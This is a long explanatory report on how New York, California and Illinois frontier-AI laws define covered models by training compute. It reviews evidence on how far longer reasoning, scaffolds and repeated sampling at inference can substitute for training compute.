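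The duties also applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million student model would therefore have had no duties. In practice the distillation clause would mostly have covered small models from companies that had also trained large ones.

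The first RAISE Act is also the only one of these state texts that clearly refers to inference compute. A large developer's testing procedure had to evaluate, among other things, whether the model could be modified, combined with other software or "executed with increased computational resources" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The bill didn't define "increased computational resources", but the natural reading includes longer reasoning, repeated sampling and running many copies at once.

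This wording was part of the duty and did not affect the trigger. A developer whose model had passed 10^26 FLOP had to consider what a user with a large token budget could do with it, but a developer whose model had used 9 × 10^25 FLOP did not, even if the token budget would have improved its model more. The bill also didn't specify how much extra computation to test, so a company could have given its model twice the usual token budget and claimed to comply, while an attacker might use a thousand times as much.

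New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had already agreed with lawmakers that they would amend it.

### What the amendments removed

The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the article and replaced it with one based on California's SB 53. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version drops the distillation clause, the $100 million cost condition and the ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

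The law also omits the wording on increased computational resources. Large developers must instead publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, such as how they assess dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. The list doesn't mention scaffolds, token budgets or modifications by other people. A developer can still cover these in its framework, but the law no longer explicitly requires it.

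Cooley describes most of the changes as bringing New York into line with California. New York may therefore have removed the distillation clause more to match California's law than because it judged distilled models safe. Companies now have one definition for both states, but it doesn't count distilled models.

### SB 53's definition, phrase by phrase

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model in two sentences. Most of the wording matters for capability added after training.

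The model must be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This excludes narrow models, including some that might be dangerous in a single field such as biology.

The model must also be one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Under this wording, a user's inference doesn't count toward the total because it doesn't train anything.

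Under SB 53, the count "shall include" the original training run. The word "include" may allow other computation that contributes to training to be counted, such as generating synthetic data. The EU's guidelines expressly count unpublished synthetic data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on synthetic text that it used another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate, the total is over the 10^26 threshold. The developer could argue that only the 9 × 10^25 belongs to the "original training run".

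The count also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition sets no end date for this later work, so work after release counts. This is clearer than the EU's recital, which refers to enhancement "prior to deployment". The count for reinforcement learning should include the compute used to generate the model's attempts, since the method can't work without them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reads the total as cumulative across the first training run and later changes. Cooley warns that post-training work could push a model over the threshold even if pretraining alone did not.

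The law doesn't define "material modifications". Because the phrase follows fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a court would probably read it to mean changes of a similar kind, such as merging two models or training new components. American courts often read general words at the end of a list this way.

Finally, the modifications are those that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The developer appears to be whoever produced the model in question. The word "preceding" covers a company that builds its next model by further training an existing one. It is harder to apply to distillation, where the developer trains a new student model and leaves the parent unchanged. New York's history supports reading the definition to exclude distillation, because the legislature deleted a distillation clause when it adopted this definition.

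### Could a scaffold or a stranger's fine-tune count?

The table applies the definition to a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10 per cent below the threshold.

| What happens next | Does it count towards 10^26? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes it with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26 | Stated in the law |
| The developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, mostly generating attempts | Yes | Reinforcement learning is in the law; including the attempts is interpretation |
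| Another company fine-tunes it with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably not for either company | Interpretation |
| The developer builds a scaffold for it | At most the tiny amount of compute used to build the scaffold | Interpretation |
| A user gives it 10 million tokens per task | No | Interpretation, but hard to dispute |
| The developer distils it into a smaller model | The parent's compute probably doesn't count for the student | Interpretation |

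SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs. This definition describes a whole product as well as a set of parameters, so a regulator could plausibly argue that a model and its scaffold together form a model, and that adding the scaffold was a material modification.

Other parts of the law suggest otherwise. To "deploy" a model means to make it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If combining a model with software were a modification, the last item would be unnecessary. The legislature also didn't repeat in SB 53 the much broader language it had passed a year earlier in SB 1047, though a vetoed bill is only weak evidence of what a later one means.

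Little would change even if the regulator won this argument. The law counts the computing used for a modification, and writing a scaffold takes almost none. Running the scaffold does take computation, but that computation doesn't produce the scaffold, so the model in the table would stay at 9 × 10^25 operations however many tasks it did.

A third party's fine-tuning raises the separate question of who owes the duties. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP has used only a hundredth of the threshold. Its model may well be a frontier model, because the total is above 10^26, but the company doesn't seem to be a frontier developer. The original developer would have no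 reason to publish a report on a modified version it didn't release, so quite possibly nobody would publish one.

Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. That is sensible because no court has settled the point, and a company that heavily modifies a model might meet the threshold on its own. But the phrase about what the person "has used" would give companies that only do ordinary fine-tuning a strong defence.

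### Where added capability enters the duties

What a model can do inside a scaffold matters more once its training has passed 10^26 FLOP. SB 53's duties centre on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Examples include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

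Under SB 53, deployment includes offering the model for combination with other software. A developer that assesses the risks of deployment should therefore consider the scaffolds its customers are likely to build. The law excludes harm from such combinations only if the model did not materially contribute to it. However, the law does not require the developer to test with a good scaffold or a large token budget. The developer chooses its own thresholds and methods and describes them in its framework.

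Developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could use a capability test, and would then have to report on a new agent product built on an old model if it performed much better than the old product. Another could use the amount of further training, and would not have to report on the same product. The frameworks are public, so outsiders can at least see which rule a company chose.

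Large developers must report to the state, normally every three months, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This matters for scaffolds because a company can use a model on its own systems, with its own tools, long before customers get it. The reports cover such use even though it doesn't count as deployment.

Incident reports are the main check after release. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge. These could include capabilities that appear only when someone builds a good enough scaffold, but the report would usually come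 after something had gone wrong. Developers are encouraged, but not required, to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

### The $500 million tier

SB 53 has a second tier, "large frontier developer", for any frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology group qualifies on the group's revenue. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI.

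| Duty in California | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
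| Send summaries of risks from internal use to the state | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face those penalties.

The duties most likely to reveal gains from scaffolds and long reasoning apply only to the upper tier. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earn $300 million in its first year. It would have to publish the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but not its findings on the model's ability to help build weapons. The revenue test keeps costs down for young companies and is easy to check from their accounts. But it measures a company's resources, so it doesn't correct for anything the compute count misses.

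SB 53's revenue tier also differs from the company-based trigger that some researchers have proposed to replace compute thresholds, because revenue matters only after a company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with $100 billion in revenue and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties as a frontier developer.

### Illinois copies the definition and adds an audit

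Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same threshold, wording on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and $500 million tier. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports, but large developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028.

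The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, also from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Developers must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. If a developer commits in its framework to tests with realistic tools and token budgets, an auditor can check that it ran them, but an auditor would have much less basis for criticising a developer that committed only to simple tests.

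Illinois legislators nearly settled who is responsible when someone modifies another developer's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, would have excluded the original trainer from the definition of a frontier developer when an unaffiliated person created a modified or derivative version. That person would have become a frontier developer if they met the definition themselves. Two days later the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) that deleted both provisions. The Senate adopted the two amendments on the same day and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House passed it by 110 votes to none.

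Neither amendment explains the deletion. The sentence about modifiers added little, because it only required them to apply the existing definition. The sentence about original trainers would have mattered more. Without it, the state could argue that an incident involving a stranger's version of an open-weight model still concerns one of the original developer's frontier models, so the developer must report it. The developer could reply that the stranger's version is a different model. The state's argument is stronger when the stranger has only added a scaffold, because the parameters are then exactly those the developer released.

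### California's annual reassessment

California's legislature expected the definition to become outdated. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions.

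SB 1047 would have given officials more power. An analysis for the California State Assembly proposed letting a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and a later version of the bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue new compute thresholds every year for both initial training and fine-tuning. The agency could have changed only those two thresholds, so it couldn't have added inference compute to the definition.

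Under SB 53 the department may recommend any change to the definitions, but it must take five considerations into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the definition will cover it
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
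- whether outsiders can verify the answer

It is hard to recommend counting users' inference in the compute total, because a developer can't know before release how long customers will let its model reason or what scaffolds they will build. The total would also change from one user to the next, and no outsider could verify it for an open-weight model running on private computers.

A lower threshold would easily meet the same criteria. Heim and Koessler suggested lowering thresholds to allow for later improvements, and both they and Hooker cite an estimate that techniques applied after training are worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model that ends up performing like one trained with 10^26 FLOP might have used only 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Allowing for the whole gain would bring California's threshold close to the EU's and would cover many more companies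 than the legislature had in mind when it wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress instead adopts its own definition and leaves the state laws in place, the department must align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

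## Longer reasoning: how far it can stand in for training compute

The more training compute longer reasoning can replace, the further legislators would have to lower a threshold to account for it. Published estimates suggest that, on many tasks, using ten to a hundred times more inference compute can substitute for about ten times more training compute. A model trained just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained well above it on those tasks. The estimates are rough because most of the evidence compares models that differ in much more than how long they reason.

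### The o3 preview of December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI let the ARC Prize foundation test an early version of o3, a reasoning model, on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent.

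ARC Prize ran o3 at two compute settings, one using about 172 times as much compute as the other. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for 100 puzzles from a non-public set.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
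| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |

ARC Prize has since recalculated the costs using the price of a later model, o3-pro, so the figures only approximate what the runs cost at the time. At o3-pro's price, the higher setting cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles, while a person would have solved them for about $5 each.

The extra compute roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, but it went into more attempts at each puzzle, and the average attempt was no longer than before. The result is good evidence that a finished model can do better with more inference compute, but poor evidence about longer reasoning.

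The jump from GPT-4o's 5 per cent came instead from training o3 to reason, which OpenAI did using three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same scores. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model from the one tested.

### What extra training did for o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out a few months before the o3 test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 at its high setting scored 77 per cent, according to Epoch AI. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and o1 scored 95 per cent.

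OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and o1 wrote far more text before answering. Its scores reflect both changes, and the long reasoning would probably have helped much less without the training. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI also thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

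The laws count a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining. If the developer of the example model used 10 per cent more compute to train it to reason, the total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model could improve as much as o1 did and still be under the EU's threshold.

The gain may not continue at that rate as compute increases. Ord reports that xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 without a large improvement. The first tenth of that compute seems to have helped much more than the rest.

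DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, is the usual example of a model that falls below the thresholds. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that it matched o1's reported performance. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains where such a figure comes from.

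DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the usual formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt, or about 2 trillion tokens in all. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the estimate for reinforcement learning is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The rate is 8 rather than 6 because comparing tokens with earlier ones takes an unusual amount of compute in DeepSeek's design.

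DeepSeek didn't publish the number of questions or attempts, so Epoch AI took both from the company's earlier work. Half as many questions would halve the figure, while a second phase of reinforcement learning may have doubled it. The total would then be between 3.6 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI called them roughly equal but expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since companies choose which of their own scores to publish.

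This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning can replace training compute than it first appears. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company knows how much less DeepSeek used. Both models reason at length, so comparing them can't show what reasoning adds. DeepSeek's pretraining was also very efficient. Even before reinforcement learning, its model easily beat Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice the compute. R1 does show that, by early 2025, a developer could come close to a leading reasoning model's performance with less than half of 10^25 FLOP.

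### A 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 model

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, imagines a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times below the EU's threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27, ten times above the American threshold. Based on Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), he estimates that using ten times more inference compute on a task is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute.

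A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold increases. If each is equivalent to tripling training compute, the model performs like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If each is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10, it performs like one trained with 10^28. Ord's figure of 10^27 is between the two. Even the low figure is eight times the EU's threshold, although this depends on the gains continuing through all four increases.

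Using 10,000 times more compute on a single task costs little. A 500-token answer would become 5 million tokens, which would have cost $11 at the $2.20 per million that DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025. It becomes expensive when many people do it. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times more compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so he expects the problem to appear first on a small number of important tasks. Someone seeking information about a weapon, for example, might need only a few good answers.

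Ord cautions that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute can get past, and that raising the plateau takes a lot of research. Models trained with more compute can also reason for longer, so he expects the most capable models to remain those trained with a great deal of it. He thinks regulators can keep the thresholds, but he would adjust them, perhaps by adding a lower one for models trained to reason.

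But he also expects the plateaus to move. His example is o3, which used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. He takes the figure from ARC Prize's results, but much of the compute in those tests came from repeated attempts.

### The trade-off curves

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote their study for Epoch AI before reasoning models existed. The tradeoff can be drawn on a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other, where a curve joins all the combinations that give the same performance. Where the curve slopes, a developer can use less training compute by using more inference. At one end of the curve extra inference stops helping, and at the other extra training stops helping, so the curve is roughly L-shaped. The longer the sloping part, the more training compute a developer can replace with inference.

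The clearest example is the board game Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson took programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and varied both their training and the number of positions they examined before each move. They fitted this equation:

Elo = E + σ(log C) + σ(log M)

Elo is playing strength, C is training compute, M is the number of positions examined and E is a constant. Each σ is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Because the two terms are added together, a program with less training can make up for the lost strength by examining more positions, until the curve for M levels off.

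For weak game-playing programs, examining 40 times more positions could replace 10 times more training compute. For strong programs, examining 13 times more positions could replace 40 times more training compute. Close to perfect play, programs needed both, and training alone couldn't bring one within 500 Elo points of perfect play.

They also studied a choice that developers make before training. A language model's loss, L, depends on its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

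L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E, A, B, a and b are constants. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by giving it fewer parameters and training it on more text. They found that using 16 times more training compute could cut running costs by a factor of 5 at equal loss. A company with many users may find that worthwhile. Its model has a high training FLOP count for its ability, but each token is cheap, so someone else can more easily afford to make it reason for longer.

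From these and two other techniques, they estimated how much training compute someone could save on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in steps or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
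| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, using many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Except in the last row, they expected combined techniques to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ord's example needs a saving of 1,000, the very top of their range. That saving would be harder to achieve on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Villalobos and Atkinson did not measure chain-of-thought reasoning, because there was too little data and because developers at the time either used it or didn't. The middle row is a judgement based mainly on techniques such as game search. Today's reasoning models may do better or worse than these figures.

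### Ruiloba Portilla's test on public benchmark results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's argument on reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla worked on it as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The institute has a stake in the answer because that ban would fail if long reasoning could easily replace training.

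He collected scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on many models, and matched them to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then did the same for groups of models that each spanned half an order of magnitude of training compute, between 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP.

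In every release period examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. These totals are for the whole benchmark, so if each run covered its 198 questions once, the averages were about 8,000 and 560 tokens per question.

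Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. His own token counts give a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and rounding can't explain the difference. Both figures fall within the 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson expected, so his general conclusion still holds, but replacing training compute takes fewer tokens than he says.

Comparing token counts may overstate the extra compute a smaller model needs. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, a model with ten times the training compute would use about 3.2 times as many FLOP per token. The smaller model would then use only about 4.5 times as many FLOP in total, even though it generates 14 times as many tokens. This is a rough calculation, and the rule fits some newer designs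 poorly.

The 70 per cent mark is also fairly low, since o1 scored 77 per cent in 2024. A model that can match larger models at 70 per cent might never match them at 90.

Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the number of tokens at which scores peaked also grew with each half-year. How steeply scores rose before the peak showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that each level of training compute puts an upper limit on what inference can add, and that thresholds are still useful. His results also show that the limit changes over time, so a regulator can't set a permanent threshold from a single measurement.

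### The two gpt-oss models

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in his study is between two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10^23, about a ninth as much. Both are below the EU's threshold. Users can set each model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla also compared how much each model gained between low and high effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more on the harder benchmarks.

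He concludes that reasoning substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but this comparison suggests the opposite. If a small model gains least on the hardest tasks, it has the most trouble catching up there. Each slope rests on just two points, so the slopes can't show where either model would level off.

*Medmarks* (2026), a set of 30 medical benchmarks, gave similar results for the same models. Higher reasoning effort improved both gpt-oss models on nearly every dataset, and larger models usually beat smaller ones among the 61 tested. There were exceptions, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, which often beat the average model of the next size up.

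### Why comparing models can't show the cause

Ruiloba Portilla lists several limits on his study. He can't tell whether the exchange rate is changing, because few public runs are left in each group once he divides them by training compute, tokens and date. The benchmarks lean towards science and questions with checkable answers. Training compute for most closed models is an estimate with wide error bars. He also didn't study repeated sampling.

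A larger data set would fix some of this, but not the basic problem that each point on his charts is a different model. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP tend to come from richer companies, which may also have better data and methods. Their advantage over models trained with 10^24 FLOP may therefore be partly due to things other than compute, and the true exchange rate could be better or worse than the one he measured.

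The number of tokens a model uses also depends partly on how well it is doing. *Medmarks* found that models generally write more on the questions they get wrong, probably because those questions are harder. A weak model can therefore use a lot of tokens and still score badly. In *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and scored 21.5 per cent, while a sister model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, averaged 26,200 tokens and scored 67.5 per cent. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the small model used more than twice as much compute and got less than a third of the score. Averaging the ten best runs in each band reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so part of the plateau on his charts may come from which models use the most tokens.

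A proper test would keep a model's parameters fixed and change only its token budget, then repeat this on models that differ only in training compute. The first step is easy, and developers already publish such results. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects several. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 67.1 per cent on eight reasoning benchmarks at one effort setting and 76.3 per cent at a higher one, which used about 2.5 times as many tokens. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went from 31.4 to 34.5 per cent on a coding benchmark with 1.5 times as many tokens.

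More reasoning can also make results worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, and found that more reasoning was associated with lower scores on complex tasks. The best token limit for one Qwen model was 2,000 on one benchmark and 1,000 on another.

Hardly anyone outside the large companies can run the second half of the test, because it requires training several large models that are identical in every other way.

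### Bigger token budgets on long tasks

Most of these benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in a single response. Longer tasks take many steps, and a model needs tokens to do the work as well as to think about it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how success on such tasks changes with the token budget.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, security and expert knowledge. They allowed between 5 and 100 million tokens per run, often ten to a thousand times the usual limit. On the five main benchmarks, when the text became too long for the model, it summarised the text and continued from the summary. It could also submit an answer, get a reply and try again. In one set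 of runs the model learned whether its answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that the answer had been received.

Larger token budgets helped substantially on most of the benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. On the medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

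AISI found that performance on long tasks with many dependent steps kept rising up to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount of success, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. A budget 20 times larger extended the security tasks that the best recent models could usually complete from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

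The tasks here differ from those on which Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Once a model has worked out the answer to a science question, more tokens can't improve it, whereas a task that takes a person a day may need millions of tokens to finish. A model that runs out of tokens fails even if it was capable of the work. AISI's figures also include the effect of repeated submissions, sometimes with a signal that an answer was wrong. Someone working on a real problem may have no such signal.

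AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the gap between newer and older models grows with the token budget. If the strongest models gain most, longer reasoning widens the gaps between models but seldom changes their order. However, AISI ordered its models by release date, because the companies don't publish their training compute. A newer model can have less training compute than an older one, so the finding doesn't show that models above a legal threshold gain more than models below it. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of the tasks, depending on the test.

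### What a model below the threshold can gain

On Villalobos and Atkinson's general estimate, 10 to 100 times more inference would make the example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the EU's threshold and just below the American one. On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, it might match a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. These comparisons are with models that answer quickly. If the model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP also reasoned for longer, the evidence from the gpt-oss models and AISI suggests it would probably outperform the example model again.

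Long reasoning doesn't give a model facts it never learned, and it helps little when the model can't tell whether its reasoning is going wrong. Both *Exstill* and Caparelli Piochi cite a finding that a small model can beat one 14 times its size by using extra compute well, but *Exstill* adds that this applies to problems the small model can already partly solve. A model far below the threshold can partly solve fewer problems, especially hard ones.

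The cost of using these gains is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year, although his other estimates range from 27 to 32,000. Even at the lowest rate, a small company could afford in a couple of years a token budget that only a large one can afford today.

How much this matters depends on what a law is meant to identify. The EU's systemic-risk class is for models that match the most advanced ones. The most advanced models also gain from longer reasoning, so a model below the threshold will rarely catch up with them this way. California's duties are about catastrophic harm, which doesn't get harder to cause as the best models improve. With enough reasoning tokens, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could become able to help cause such harm while staying well behind the leading models.

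## Repeated attempts at one task

A model that reasons for longer is still working on one answer, so an early mistake can spoil the rest, and on many tasks the gains level off. In repeated sampling, each attempt starts afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. The attempts can also run in parallel, so a hundred may take little longer than one. But the user then has a hundred answers and needs to know which, if any, is right.

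### The formula

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. The model fails once with probability 1 − p and fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model has a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so it succeeds at least once about 87 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent with ten attempts and about 50 per cent with 35.

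The formula is useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer and the attempts do not all fail for the same reason.

### Tasks with no chance of success

If a model lacks a fact it needs, or misreads a question the same way every time, p is 0 and more attempts don't help. A benchmark score can hide this because it is an average over many tasks. The table shows three ways a model could score 2 per cent on 100 tasks with one attempt each, and how many tasks it would be expected to solve with more attempts in each case.

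| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on all 100 tasks | 18 | 87 | 100 |
| 4% on 50 tasks, 0 on the other 50 | 17 | 49 | 50 |
| 10% on 20 tasks, 0 on the other 80 | 13 | 20 | 20 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general result that putting the average p into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once. Coverage cannot exceed the share of tasks on which p is above 0.

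The probability of success, p, usually varies widely across real tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that each problem follows the formula, but the average over many problems improves much more slowly, along a power law. The model solves the easy problems early, so later attempts go to problems with a tiny p. If the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to n^−0.25, for example, halving it takes 16 times as many attempts.

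On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs and eight in total, so it solved four problems both times. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs would have had less than one solved problem in common on average.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times independently, with the same prompt and settings. Their five benchmarks covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs and requests. On SWE-bench Lite they stopped at 250 attempts to save money, because each attempt was a full session in which the model used tools to read and edit code.

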